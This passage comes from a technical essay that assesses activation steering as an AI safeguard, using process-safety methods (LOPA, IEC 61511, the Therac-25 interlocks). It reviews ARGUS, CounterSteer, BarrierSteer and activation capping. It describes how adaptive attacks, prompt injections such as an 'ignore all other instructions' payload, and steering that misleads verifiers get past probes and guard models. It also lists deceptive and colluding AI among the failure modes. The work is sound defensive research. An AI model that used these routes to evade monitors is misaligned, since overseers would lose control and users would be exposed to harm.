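Probes help explain the result. A probe on the attacker's text could not predict which of these instructions the model would follow, scoring 0.527 where 0.5 is chance. Probes could read the decision only later, as the model wrote out the altered detail. A probe on the retrieved text would therefore have been a bad backup for steering, because both act before the model's activations reveal the decision.

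*Defense Complementarity*, from the software project Vauban, reports that steering and input sanitisation (rewriting a prompt to remove suspicious content) fail on different attacks. On a small Qwen model, conditional steering blocked 70.6% of attacks, input sanitisation blocked 23.5%, and the two together blocked 88.2%. The reported correlation is −0.52. A negative correlation would be valuable, but this is very thin evidence for one. The project gives a sample of 34 attack configurations, but all three percentages also fit a sample of 17. With 17, two attacks would have got past both defences, compared with about four if the defences failed independently. The project's documentation also gives conflicting accounts of which attacks input sanitisation misses.

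### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

With so little data on steering, Dung and Mai took a theoretical approach. They considered seven ways of making AI systems safe and asked which of seven conditions would defeat each one:

- **Cost:** safety costs more than developers are willing or able to pay.
- **Capability:** AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to feign good behaviour.
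- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine oversight.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour in general.
- **Evaluation:** checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** training for good behaviour has dangerous effects in new situations.

| Technique | What it involves | Conditions that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training on people's ratings | All except cost and collusion |
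| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Training on an AI's ratings | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | All except deception (cost unclear) |
| Representation engineering | Finding and changing a model's internal representations | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed AI that explains and predicts but has no goals | Cost (capability and collusion unclear) |
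| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then train a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses. Activation steering is a form of representation engineering, which does well in the table. Both conditions that defeat representation engineering also defeat training on human feedback, but it handles three other conditions that such training does not. Dung and Mai single out the combination of representation engineering and debate because only dangerous generalisation clearly defeats both.

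They call the analysis exploratory, and it seems to rate steering too favourably. The table rates the side effects of representation engineering as minor, but several of the refusal vectors described earlier made models refuse harmless requests or lose much of their mathematical ability. None of the seven conditions covers how steering's effect varies between inputs. The table's yes-or-no answers also cannot show how often two techniques would fail together. It is more useful as a list of possible shared causes of failure to investigate. Dung told Foom, an online magazine, that there had been little systematic thinking of this kind about AI safety.

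### Attackers who look for shared failures

A reader of Foom's article raised the more basic objection that studying correlations is pointless if an intelligent adversary can make safeguards fail together when they normally wouldn't. The article's writer accepted the criticism.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show that an attacker can remove the protection a probe adds to a guard model. On 100 plainly worded harmful requests, the middle-layer probe missed 11 and the guard model missed two, so at most two requests could have got past both. The probe then missed all 300 prompts that the automated search had tailored to it, so any of those that also got past the guard model would have defeated both safeguards.

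A correlation coefficient would not have revealed this problem, because if one safeguard fails on every input, its failures have zero covariance with those of any other safeguard. The rate at which both fail is then the failure rate of the other safeguard.

The guard model may also be unreliable. It let through 3% of attacks from the first search but 19% from a second kind of automated attack, which tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. Researchers have also defeated layered systems one layer at a time.

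Shared causes of failure still matter because they affect how hard an attacker has to work. If steering and a probe depend on the same activations, one disguise may get a request past both. An attacker would need a separate way around a rule that stops an agent from sending files outside the company, because disguising the request does not affect that rule.

The objection applies more strongly to the measured correlations, because each one holds only for the mix of demands used to measure it. When developers estimate how different their safeguards are, Alotaibi and Ahmed advise them to state which attack they used and to treat an estimate from a weak attack as an upper bound.

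## Would steering qualify as a protection layer under process-safety rules?

Until somebody measures how often steering and other safeguards fail together, an assessor has to decide from incomplete evidence how much safety credit to give steering. Engineers in oil refineries and chemical plants routinely make similar decisions, usually with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which gives credit only to safeguards that meet written criteria.

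### How the analysis works

LOPA takes one cause and one consequence at a time. The analyst estimates how often the cause occurs, $f_0$, and multiplies it by the probability of failure on demand, $q_i$, of each independent protection layer:

$$f = f_0 \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

The result is the expected frequency of the accident, which the analyst compares with a tolerable frequency. *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides from the consultancy Kenexis, uses a distillation column as an example. A control loop fails about once in ten years and lets the pressure rise. A relief valve fails on 1% of demands, and the analyst credits no other safeguard, so the column would rupture about once in 1,000 years. The target is once in 100,000 years, so the plant needs further protection to cut the risk by a factor of 100.

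This is the same multiplication that goes wrong when safeguards fail on the same demands, so the method has strict rules about which safeguards may enter it. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* gives three minimum criteria:

- **Effective:** the safeguard prevents the consequence when it works as designed.
- **Independent:** its performance does not depend on the initiating event, on the failure of another credited layer, or on the conditions that made that layer fail.
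- **Auditable:** people can check periodically that it works and achieves the claimed failure rate.

A longer list from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, adds security against unauthorised changes and a formal process for approving changes. The Kenexis slides also require each layer to reduce risk at least tenfold, which means a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 or less.

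That threshold excludes many safeguards that are worth having. In the made-up example where steering reduces the number of harmful requests that get through from 100 to 80 out of 10,000, it cuts the risk by a factor of 1.25, so the steering vector would get no credit under LOPA. AlphaSteer, the most promising of the refusal methods described earlier, reduced successful attacks on Llama from 52% to 8%, but that factor of 6.5 also falls short.

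### A control system or a trip?

Every plant has a basic process control system, which keeps temperatures, pressures and flows in their normal range. Many also have trips, which do nothing until a sensor detects a dangerous condition and then shut the process down. Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a member of the American committee on the standard for trips, explains the difference using a fired heater, where liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow drops, the tubes overheat and can burst. The trip cuts off the fuel, but restarting the furnace is slow and expensive. Some plants therefore delay the trip and program the control system to turn the flame down to a minimum first.

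Turning down the flame makes the plant safer, so operators want credit for it. IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), limits how much they can claim. The first edition, IEC (2003), kept the risk reduction factor for an ordinary control system below 10, and the current edition, from 2016, allows up to 10. To claim that much, operators must document and test the function. A control loop whose failure started the incident should get no credit for stopping it. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* adds that the control system can supply at most two protection layers in a scenario, for a combined factor of 100.

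Plain steering resembles the control system much more than the trip. It acts on every token, even when there is no danger, and has no sensor to detect a demand. It also runs inside the equipment it is supposed to correct. It can even cause the problem itself by undoing a refusal. LOPA would treat that as a separate scenario in which steering is the initiating cause and could not be credited as a protection layer.

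Conditional steering is closer to a trip because it switches on only in response to a signal. But that signal comes from the model's own activations, and Marszal warns about sharing sensors in this way. If a faulty flow sensor caused the low flow, the operator can't expect the same sensor to detect it. Similarly, a disguised request that misleads the model may also prevent the steering from switching on.

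A further obstacle is that a protection layer must be independent of the other safeguards. According to *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), two control loops count as two layers only if they have separate sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and valves. They may share only the backplane that connects the cards. Refusal training and steering share the whole model. If layers are not independent, analysts cannot use LOPA and need fault trees or event trees, which can represent shared causes.

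The simplest remedy is to treat the steered model as one layer and measure one failure rate for it. A developer who lists refusal training, a system prompt and a steering vector as three layers repeats a mistake that Bridges and Dowell, two of LOPA's originators, have seen in industry. Some companies count a single trip with two sensors and two valves as two trips with one of each. This lowers the calculated failure rate only because the calculation ignores the logic unit that both halves share.

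Until recently, engineers had no agreed standard for managing safeguards credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 or less. According to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, an American standard published in late 2025 fills that gap. Companies that follow it list the functions they rely on, test them, keep records, and control any change or temporary bypass. Angela Summers, who co-chaired the committee, recalls accidents in which the function that failed was a bypassed or poorly managed interlock. A steering vector credited with a similarly modest risk reduction would belong in this category of safeguards.

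### Borrowed numbers

Bridges and Dowell consider it a major problem that analysts pick failure rates from a list without checking that their own equipment achieves them. For instance, an example table in the first LOPA textbook gave a relief valve a failure rate of 0.001, but a later committee concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more likely. Several companies then found that staff had left a shut-off valve next to the relief valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, despite a tag showing that it was open. A relief valve cannot work when the shut-off valve is closed, so the committee decided that analysts should assume a failure rate of 0.1 for any relief valve with a shut-off valve beside it until the site proves that its own rate is lower.

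A claimed failure rate has to cover everything the safeguard needs to work. For steering, that includes the software that adds the vector. If an engineer updates the model and forgets the vector, or applies it at the wrong layer, the model still produces fluent answers and nobody gets a warning.

Failure rates also depend on the conditions of use. A relief valve that handles clean gas is much more reliable than one that handles acid. Similarly, a steering vector's failure rate on one model's benchmark questions may be a poor guide to its failure rate with another model's users. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) shows how an AI developer might borrow reliability figures from different conditions. It assigns one safeguard of a caregiving robot a 95% chance of working, based partly on how well other systems did in web tasks and simulated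 robot tasks. The paper reasonably offers the figure as an illustration and not as a way to certify a robot, but a safety case could not use it.

Even in careful risk estimates, each factor is usually uncertain by ten times in either direction, according to Bridges and colleagues. They do not expect the errors to cancel, because the same managers and maintenance systems affect every layer, so the failure rates tend to rise or fall together. They regard any calculated risk below one accident in 10,000 years as meaningless. Their evidence is from nuclear power. By their account, licensing studies predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years, but there were five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, a rate more than 500 times as high. The comparison is crude because it pools different designs and countries, but an error that large is hard to explain by pooling alone.

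### Two hazards compared

Primatech notes that the same safeguard may qualify for one scenario and not for another. A chatbot developer might use steering against two hazards. In the first, a user talks at length about giving up a prescribed medicine, and the model gradually becomes sycophantic and endorses the plan, so the developer steers against sycophancy. In the second, a person keeps rewording a request for chemical weapon instructions until the model answers, so the developer steers towards refusal.

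| Criterion | Endorsing a harmful plan | Helping with a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Effective, with a failure rate of 0.1 or less | Possible, but unproven | Unproven, and published results under attack fall short |
| Independent of the initiating event | Largely | No |
| Independent of the model's training | No | No |
| Auditable | Yes, with ordinary conversations | Only in part |
| Secure against unauthorised change | Yes, if the company hosts the model | Yes, if the company hosts the model |
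| Covered by change control | Yes, if the company retests after updates | Yes, if the company retests after updates |

The hazards differ most in whether steering is independent of the initiating event. The user with the medicine isn't trying to defeat the steering. Some ways of describing the plan will be anti-steerable, but the user has no reason to look for them. In the weapon scenario, the initiating event is the attacker's request, and the attacker words it to get past the safeguards. A request that has defeated the refusal training is also more likely than average to defeat steering, for the reasons that make safeguards on one model overlap.

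Auditing is also easier when the risk is a model approving a bad decision than when it is a model helping to build a weapon. People often seek approval for bad decisions, and a doctor can judge whether an answer was acceptable. Serious attempts to build weapons are rare, so a company has few real examples to test with, and a grader needs expert knowledge to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous.

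For sycophancy, a model with steering could qualify as one layer credited with a tenfold risk reduction, if tests on the deployed system support it. Steering would get no separate credit, but a measured improvement from it could raise the layer to the threshold. The developer would also have to show that the vector does not weaken refusals of other harmful requests, since each of those is a separate scenario.

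On present evidence, steering should get no credit in the weapon scenario. The harm is so severe that the stack as a whole must reduce risk by a very large factor, and the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 has special rules for such cases. According to Kenexis, the rules apply when instruments and controls have to reduce risk by a factor of 10,000 or more. Engineers must first reconsider whether they can make the process safer or use a different kind of protection. Then they must check again for common causes of failure and, as a last resort, calculate the effect of the dependencies. For a chatbot, a safer process might mean a model that never learned the dangerous chemistry, and access controls would be a different kind of protection.

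### Tests that could earn credit

A company first needs a sample of real demands. It can start with harmful requests from its logs, but if it takes only those that its classifiers flagged, it leaves out the requests for which a second safeguard matters most. It therefore also needs people to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. For rare hazards it will have to write some test requests itself, and the result will depend on how well it guesses what real ones look like.

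The company then runs the complete stack on every request twice, once with steering and once without. In the made-up example of 10,000 harmful requests, the results would be:

| | Harmful with steering | Safe with steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful without steering** | 70 | 30 |
| **Safe without steering** | 10 | 9,890 |

Only the 40 requests where the two runs disagree help show whether steering works. The standard error of the net reduction of 20 failures is about $\sqrt{30+10} = 6.3$, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 32 fewer failures. If the company had tested each version on its own sample of 10,000 requests, the standard error would have been about $\sqrt{100+80} = 13.4$. The interval would have run from 6 more failures to 46 fewer, so the company could not have told whether steering helped.

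Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so some answers will change between runs even if steering does nothing. The company should run the unsteered stack a second time and count how many answers change. If 8 requests became safe and 8 became harmful between the two unsteered runs, most of the 10 apparent spoilages might be due to chance.

To reduce failures by a factor of 10, steering would have to cut them from 100 to 10, counting any good answers it spoils. A vector that fixed 95 of the 100 failures could spoil at most 5 of the other 9,900 answers, or about 0.05%.

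### How many trials are enough

Suppose a safeguard fails on a share $p$ of demands. The chance that it survives $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

This works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Zero failures in $n$ trials therefore bounds the failure rate at about $3/n$. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same numbers as the middle column below. The last column shows how many trials the company needs if one of them fails.

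| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 470 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

What counts as a trial depends on the claim. For a claim about the whole stack, every harmful request is a trial, but for a claim about steering as a backup, only the requests that the rest of the stack misses count. If the rest of the stack misses 1% of harmful requests, the company needs about 3,000 harmful requests to get the 30 trials for a factor of 10. To show that steering fails on no more than one in a thousand of those misses, it would need about 300,000 harmful requests, and it would still have to count spoiled answers separately.

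Ladkin and Littlewood warn that engineers often "put in the numbers" without checking that the mathematics applies. One condition is that testers detect every failure, but human and model graders both miss some harmful answers. If a grader catches a share $d$ of them, observing no failures in $n$ trials bounds the true failure rate at $3/(nd)$ rather than $3/n$. With 3,000 trials and a grader that catches 80%, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.00125. This correction is small, but it assumes that the company knows $d$ and that the grader does not tend to miss the same disguised answers that get past the other safeguards.

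The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of 30 requests contain much less information than 3,000 separate requests. Messages within a conversation may not be independent either, because an early message can affect a later answer. For programs that remember earlier inputs, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) counts the whole sequence from one fresh start to the next as a single input. By that rule, an attack that builds up over ten messages is one trial. A chatbot that remembers users between conversations never starts afresh, so the company would have to reset its memory for the test or treat each user's whole history as one input.

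The hardest condition is that future inputs must follow the same distribution as the test inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution be identical and explain why a similar one isn't enough. Some industrial software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs, and it stops doing its normal job while in that mode. A buyer might have a long record of faultless operation in which that combination never occurred. If it occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise identical.

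A jailbreak is an input of that kind that somebody has deliberately searched for. Evaluators therefore need adaptive testing as well as random sampling. In adaptive testing, skilled attackers work against the steered system and adjust their requests based on its answers. The $3/n$ rule does not apply to their results, because they choose their trials. They can report whether they found a way through, how much effort it took, and whether it works again. For the weapon scenario, one request that works reliably is enough to refute a claim of 0.1, because the next attacker can copy it.

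Test results soon go out of date. An updated model needs a new vector, or at least a new test of the old one, and replacing a classifier also requires a retest. The company should draw new requests for each test, because engineers who tune a vector against the old ones will improve its score on those requests more than its performance in use.

### Random faults, systematic faults and attackers

One could object that these rules don't suit steering because they were written for equipment such as valves and sensors, which wear out at random, whereas people can deliberately reword a prompt to get past steering.

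The standards cover more than the first half of the objection implies. They distinguish random hardware failures from systematic ones, and steering's failures are systematic. IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", a wording discussed in *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018). Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar can remove such a failure. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the example of a design error that makes a system fail on "some particular combination of inputs", which is a fair description of an anti-steerable input. Under Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, designers must deal with both kinds of failure before anyone relies on a protection layer.

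This distinction changes how to calculate the accident rate. Bridges and colleagues describe a layer with a failure rate of 0.01 that staff test once a year and that faces ten demands a year. The failure rate implies that the layer breaks down only about once in 50 years, so accidents can't be much more frequent than that, even though multiplying the failure rate by the number of demands gives one accident every ten years. Steering has no such limit. If it fails on 1% of inputs, ten times as many demands produce ten times as many failures, and repairs between tests don't reduce them.

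Engineers disagree about whether to quantify systematic failures. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 states that they cannot be quantified statistically because the events leading to them are too hard to predict. IEC 61508 instead uses "systematic capability", which *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) describes as a non-numerical judgement of how suitable a component is for a given safety function. On that view, no number of successful trials would be enough for steering. The developer would have to show that its design keeps systematic faults out, but nobody can yet predict which inputs a steering vector will fail on.

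Ladkin and Littlewood, by contrast, accept statistical evidence for software under strict conditions. Even if a fault is deterministic, testers can measure its failure rate when demands arrive unpredictably from a stable population. This view is the better one for the sycophancy scenario, because next month's users will probably resemble this month's, although a company could never show that the two populations are identical. It helps little with the weapon scenario, where a published jailbreak can change the population overnight.

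The second half of the objection, about attackers, is harder to answer, although the standards now address attacks. Since 2016, IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment, which Kenexis describes as extending the analysis to deliberate attacks. The third edition of IEC 61508, on which voting closed in November 2026, sets requirements on malicious action only for the hazard and risk analysis and refers engineers to separate security standards for the rest (IEC, 2026). The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers two of three classes of AI software, and covers the second class only in combination with a further specification. According to ISO/IEC, one part of that specification was still a committee draft in April 2026.

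None of these documents contains a method developers can use to convert resistance to attack into a probability of failure on demand. An assessor can still use LOPA's criteria to refuse steering credit as protection against a determined attacker, but could not use LOPA's arithmetic to work out how much credit it should get.

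## Can an interlock make an unreliable control safe to use?

An assessor who follows LOPA's rules has to know how often a control fails before giving it credit, and nobody knows this for steering under attack. Engineers can sometimes avoid relying on that failure rate by using an interlock, which blocks an action unless a stated condition is confirmed. A microwave oven, for example, runs only if a switch confirms that the door is closed. The switch is also fail-safe, meaning its failure leaves the system in a safe state. If its wire breaks, the oven stays off.

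An interlock on a steered model releases an answer only if a separate check, the verifier, has found it safe. A fail-safe design also withholds the answer if the verifier crashes or runs out of time. The developer doesn't have to predict which inputs are anti-steerable, because the verifier checks every answer.

### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal, when only eleven of the machines were installed. The machine treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays, and a turntable had to be in a different position for each. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation and independent circuits that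 monitored the electron beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

Two of the overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, after an operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds of entering them. The machine took about that long to set its magnets, and the software stopped detecting corrections after the first part of that process. The screen showed the new settings while the machine kept some of the old ones, and the software apparently had no check for the mismatch.

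The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but nobody recognised it until after the Therac-25 accidents. According to Create Digital, an Australian engineering publication, the error blew a fuse in the Therac-20's hardware interlock and so never injured a patient. The interlock made the faulty software safe to use, but it also hid the fault. The Therac-20's good record was evidence about the software and the interlock together, yet AECL reused some of the software in the Therac-25, which lacked the interlock. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software errors and, without justification, put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion.

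AECL's first remedy for the Therac-25 was to tell hospitals to remove the cursor-up key and tape its switch contacts open. This blocked one way of triggering one fault, much as banning the wording of a published jailbreak does. In January 1987, before AECL had installed more general fixes, a different software error in Yakima, Washington, let the beam come on with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The interlock meant to prevent this was part of the same software and failed.

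AECL's corrective plan for the Therac-25 included a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single abnormally high pulse, whatever the cause, without relying on the software. But thirty years later, Leveson notes in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Coverage

An interlock helps only with the failures it detects and handles. *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Dugan and Trivedi, 1989) defines coverage as the probability that a system recovers when a fault occurs. If coverage is low, adding a backup can make the system less reliable.

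Suppose a unit works with probability $p$, and an engineer adds a second identical unit that fails independently. If both work, which has probability $p^2$, the system works. If exactly one works, which has probability $2p(1-p)$, the system has to detect the failure and rely on the good unit. It manages this with probability $c$, the coverage. The reliability of the pair is therefore

$$R = p^2 + 2cp(1-p)$$

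Subtracting the reliability of a single unit gives

$$R - p = p(1-p)(2c-1)$$

This is positive only if $c$ is greater than one half. With $p = 0.9$, perfect coverage raises reliability from 90% to 99%, but coverage of 0.3 lowers it to 86.4%. A failure is more likely with two units than with one, so the system has to handle more than half of the single failures to be more reliable than one unit.

Small gaps in coverage matter most when the units are very reliable. If each unit fails once in a thousand uses, a pair with perfect coverage fails once in a million. With 99% coverage, the pair fails about 21 times in a million, and in nearly all of those cases only one unit has failed. Arnold (1973) showed a similar effect in repairable duplicated systems, where even a small number of faults that disable the whole system can severely shorten the time between failures.

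The lesson about undetected failures applies to steering, although the threshold of one half doesn't directly apply because steering isn't a spare unit. Plain steering can't detect its own failures, so its coverage is zero unless another safeguard detects some of them.

Dugan and Trivedi also found that trying to recover from an error can make a system less reliable than taking the affected component out of service. Steering the model on a suspicious request is an attempt at recovery, while refusing the request is like taking the component out of service. Once a detector has flagged a request, a developer therefore needs a reason to steer instead of refusing, and the usual reason is that the user may still deserve a useful answer.

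### Detect, steer, verify, then release or block

A complete interlock for steering has four steps:

1. **Detect:** a probe or classifier decides whether the request needs steering, which spares ordinary requests the side effects.
2. **Steer:** the system alters the activations while the model writes its answer.
3. **Verify:** a second check examines the result.
4. **Release or block:** the user gets the answer only if the verifier has passed it.

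Let $h$ be the share of harmful demands that still produce a harmful answer after steering, and let $m_s$ be the share of those answers that the verifier misses. The share of demands that end in harm, which engineers might call the leakage, is

$$L = h\,m_s \le m_s$$

The inequality holds because $h$ cannot exceed 1. Even if steering did nothing, or undid every refusal the model would have given, the leakage could not exceed the verifier's miss rate on steered answers. A developer who has shown that this rate is at most 2% can claim a leakage of at most 2% without knowing anything about the steering vector. The safety claim therefore depends on the verifier, and steering mainly reduces how many answers the system has to block.

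The bound depends on the verifier checking every answer. Some systems run it only when the detector has flagged the request, to save computing. If the detector flags a share $d$ of harmful demands, and the unsteered model answers a share $h_0$ of the rest harmfully, the leakage becomes

$$L = (1-d)\,h_0 + d\,h\,m_s$$

A perfect verifier makes the second term zero but does nothing about the first.

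### ARGUS

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *ARGUS*, a system with all of these steps. It defends models that accept images, video or audio against indirect prompt injection, such as text in a picture that tells the model to ignore the user. They trained probes to distinguish activations in which the model follows the user's instruction from those in which it follows the attacker's. The probes also supply the steering directions.

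A separate probe in an early layer first decides whether the input contains an injected instruction. If it does, ARGUS steers in the middle layers. The push for the first token has a fixed strength, and later pushes are only as large as the current activation requires. Write $w \cdot a + b$ for a probe's score, where a positive score means that the model is following the attacker. The strength is

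$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\ \frac{w \cdot a + b + \tau}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\right)$$

and ARGUS subtracts $\alpha w$ from the activation. This brings the score down to $-\tau$, a typical value for a model following its user, and leaves activations that are already beyond that point alone. When the model reaches the last token, a probe in a later layer checks whether it is still following the attacker. If so, ARGUS replaces the whole answer with a refusal.

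Lu and colleagues ran 1,000 test inputs for each medium, using models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Attacks that succeeded | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.1% | 28.2% | 12.6% |
| Detection and steering, no final filter | 4.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Full system | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The difference between the last two rows gives an estimate of $m_s$. The filter missed about 1 of 43 steering failures for images, 1 of 8 for video and none of 10 for audio. The total is 2 of 61, or 3%, but with so few steering failures the true rate could be as high as 10%. The small leakage in the last row is therefore much better established than the filter's reliability.

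The detector flagged every injected input in the test, so ARGUS could have stopped every attack by refusing those inputs, but users would then have got no answers to their questions about them. Steering's main contribution here was to let the model keep giving useful answers. With steering and the filter, the model correctly answered 46.3% of users' questions about injected images, compared with 30.9% with no defence and 49.6% when the images contained no injection.

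ARGUS runs the steering and the filter only after the detector fires. If the detector missed 2% of image attacks and the model obeyed a quarter of those, the same share it obeyed without a defence, the leakage would rise by 0.5 percentage points, to six times the measured rate. The detector could miss that many if the attack were less familiar. The test used one fixed attack, an instruction to ignore all other instructions and print a random string, and nobody tried to evade the defence.

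### Three methods without a verifier

Other recent methods limit when or how strongly steering acts, but don't check the model's answer. CounterSteer, Russinovich's defence against injected instructions, weakens a direction in the activations of all retrieved text. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, which corrects activations that cross a learned safety boundary. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduced activation capping, which keeps a model from drifting away from its usual assistant character.

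| Method | What triggers it | What bounds the push | What checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGUS | A probe that detects injected instructions | After the first token, only what is needed to reach a safe probe score | A probe at the last token |
| CounterSteer | Any text that a tool returns | A fixed strength, with the activation's length unchanged | Nothing |
| BarrierSteer | An activation that violates the learned boundary | The smallest change that meets a safety condition | Nothing |
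| Activation capping | An activation below a floor | The distance to the floor | Nothing |

CounterSteer is always on for retrieved text, so an attacker has no detector to fool. Russinovich relies instead on tests before deployment. A steering direction passes only if subtracting it makes the model follow injected instructions less often, adding it makes the model follow them more often, and neither stops the model from doing its work. These tests ruled out one direction that separated attacks cleanly from other text but barely changed attack success when used for steering (29.9% with it and 30.3% without).

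These tests are valuable, but they are more like inspecting a new machine than adding an interlock, because they can't stop a particular bad answer. On gpt-oss-20b, an automated attacker that kept rewriting its injections succeeded 67% of the time against the undefended agent and 17.5% against the agent with CounterSteer. CounterSteer has no mechanism to detect the attacks that still succeed.

Attackers could also try to exploit the fixed strength by finding text that makes the activations longer, since the same push turns longer activations less. Russinovich found that activations 1.25 times as long were enough to let some attacks through again, but the best text he could find lengthened them by only about 1%.

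BarrierSteer uses a small neural network $b$, trained so that $b(a)$ is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. When an activation is on the unsafe side, the method looks for the smallest change to the model's next step $u$ that satisfies

$$\nabla b(a) \cdot u + \alpha\, b(a) \ge 0$$

The first term approximates the change in $b$, so the condition requires a step back towards safety in proportion to the size of the violation. At the default setting, $\alpha = 0.01$, one step has to correct only about 1% of the violation. An activation can therefore satisfy the condition and still be on the unsafe side.

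Tran and colleagues prove that the steering satisfies this condition under certain assumptions, but they note that the guarantee covers activations, not text, and depends on the boundary being right. These limits matter in practice. Across four models, BarrierSteer cut the success rates of nine standard attacks from between 6% and 51% to at most 1.3%, but an attack that adapted to the defence still succeeded between 1.6% and 53% of the time.

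Activation capping works along the assistant axis, a direction $v$ that separates a model's default assistant state from states in which it plays other characters. The update is

$$a' = a - v \cdot \min(a \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $\tau$ is the floor. If $v$ has length 1 and the floor is 5, an activation that measures 3 along the axis gets a push of 2, and one that measures 7 stays the same. In experiments on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping 8 and 16 layers respectively cut harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Those jailbreaks had worked at least 65% of the time, so about a quarter or more still got through.

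A floor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged in one setting may alter them in another. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured Qwen3-32B's default state in 31 languages. Only the English state was above the floor derived from English text. In the other 30 languages, capping would alter the model's ordinary replies, most of all in languages with little text on the web.

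Capping also shows how steering can defeat a check. After capping, every activation has a projection of at least $\tau$ onto the assistant axis, whatever the model writes, so a probe that read the same axis at the same layer would pass every answer, including the harmful ones.

### When steering misleads the verifier

ARGUS avoids this extreme by placing its filter several layers after the steering, so the layers in between can process the change first. But the filter is still a probe for the distinction that the steering manipulates, and Lu and colleagues trained it on activations without steering. It caught 59 of 61 cases in their test, which suggests that the steering did not interfere with it much. None of their ablations (tests with one part removed) ran the filter without steering, so they can't show whether steering made detection harder.

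To see how much could go wrong, suppose a model would answer 1,000 harmful requests, and a verifier used on its own would miss 5% of those answers. If steering makes 810 of the answers safe, the verifier has to catch the other 190.

| | Harmful answers reaching the verifier | Share it misses | Harmful answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Steering, verifier unaffected | 190 | 5% | About 10 |
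| Steering fixes only answers the verifier would have caught | 190 | 26% | 50 |
| Steering also makes activations look safe | 190 | 50% | 95 |

In the last row, steering prevented 81% of the harmful answers but nearly doubled the harm. A developer who measured steering and the verifier separately would have expected about 10 failures. The 9.5% leakage is still below the bound, but that bound is the verifier's 50% miss rate on steered answers. The 5% miss rate was measured on answers without steering.

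If $m_0$ is the verifier's miss rate without steering, adding steering reduces the leakage only if

$$m_s < \frac{m_0}{h}$$

In the example, that means a miss rate below $0.05/0.19$, or 26%. The third row shows why this is the threshold. If steering fixed only easy cases and left all 50 answers that the verifier misses, the verifier's miss rate would rise to 26% even though the remaining answers looked the same as before. A rate above 26% would mean that the verifier was now missing harmful answers it used to catch.

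Steering can lose its whole benefit without a large change in activations. Suppose the probe's scores for harmful answers follow a bell curve, and the probe misses the 5% that fall on the safe side of the threshold. If the harmful answers that remain after steering are a typical mix, but their scores shift one standard deviation towards safety, the miss rate rises to about 26%, which cancels the benefit. A shift of 1.6 standard deviations raises it to about half.

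Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, worked out the general theory for a program and a checker that looks for errors in its output. They observe that engineers treat checkers as obviously good practice and rarely examine them as critically as redundant programs. But a checker's coverage, the fraction of errors it catches, depends on the program it checks. In principle, changing the program or how it is used could move the coverage to any value between 0 and 1. Even an improvement to the program can make the system worse if it removes errors that the checker caught and introduces others that it misses.

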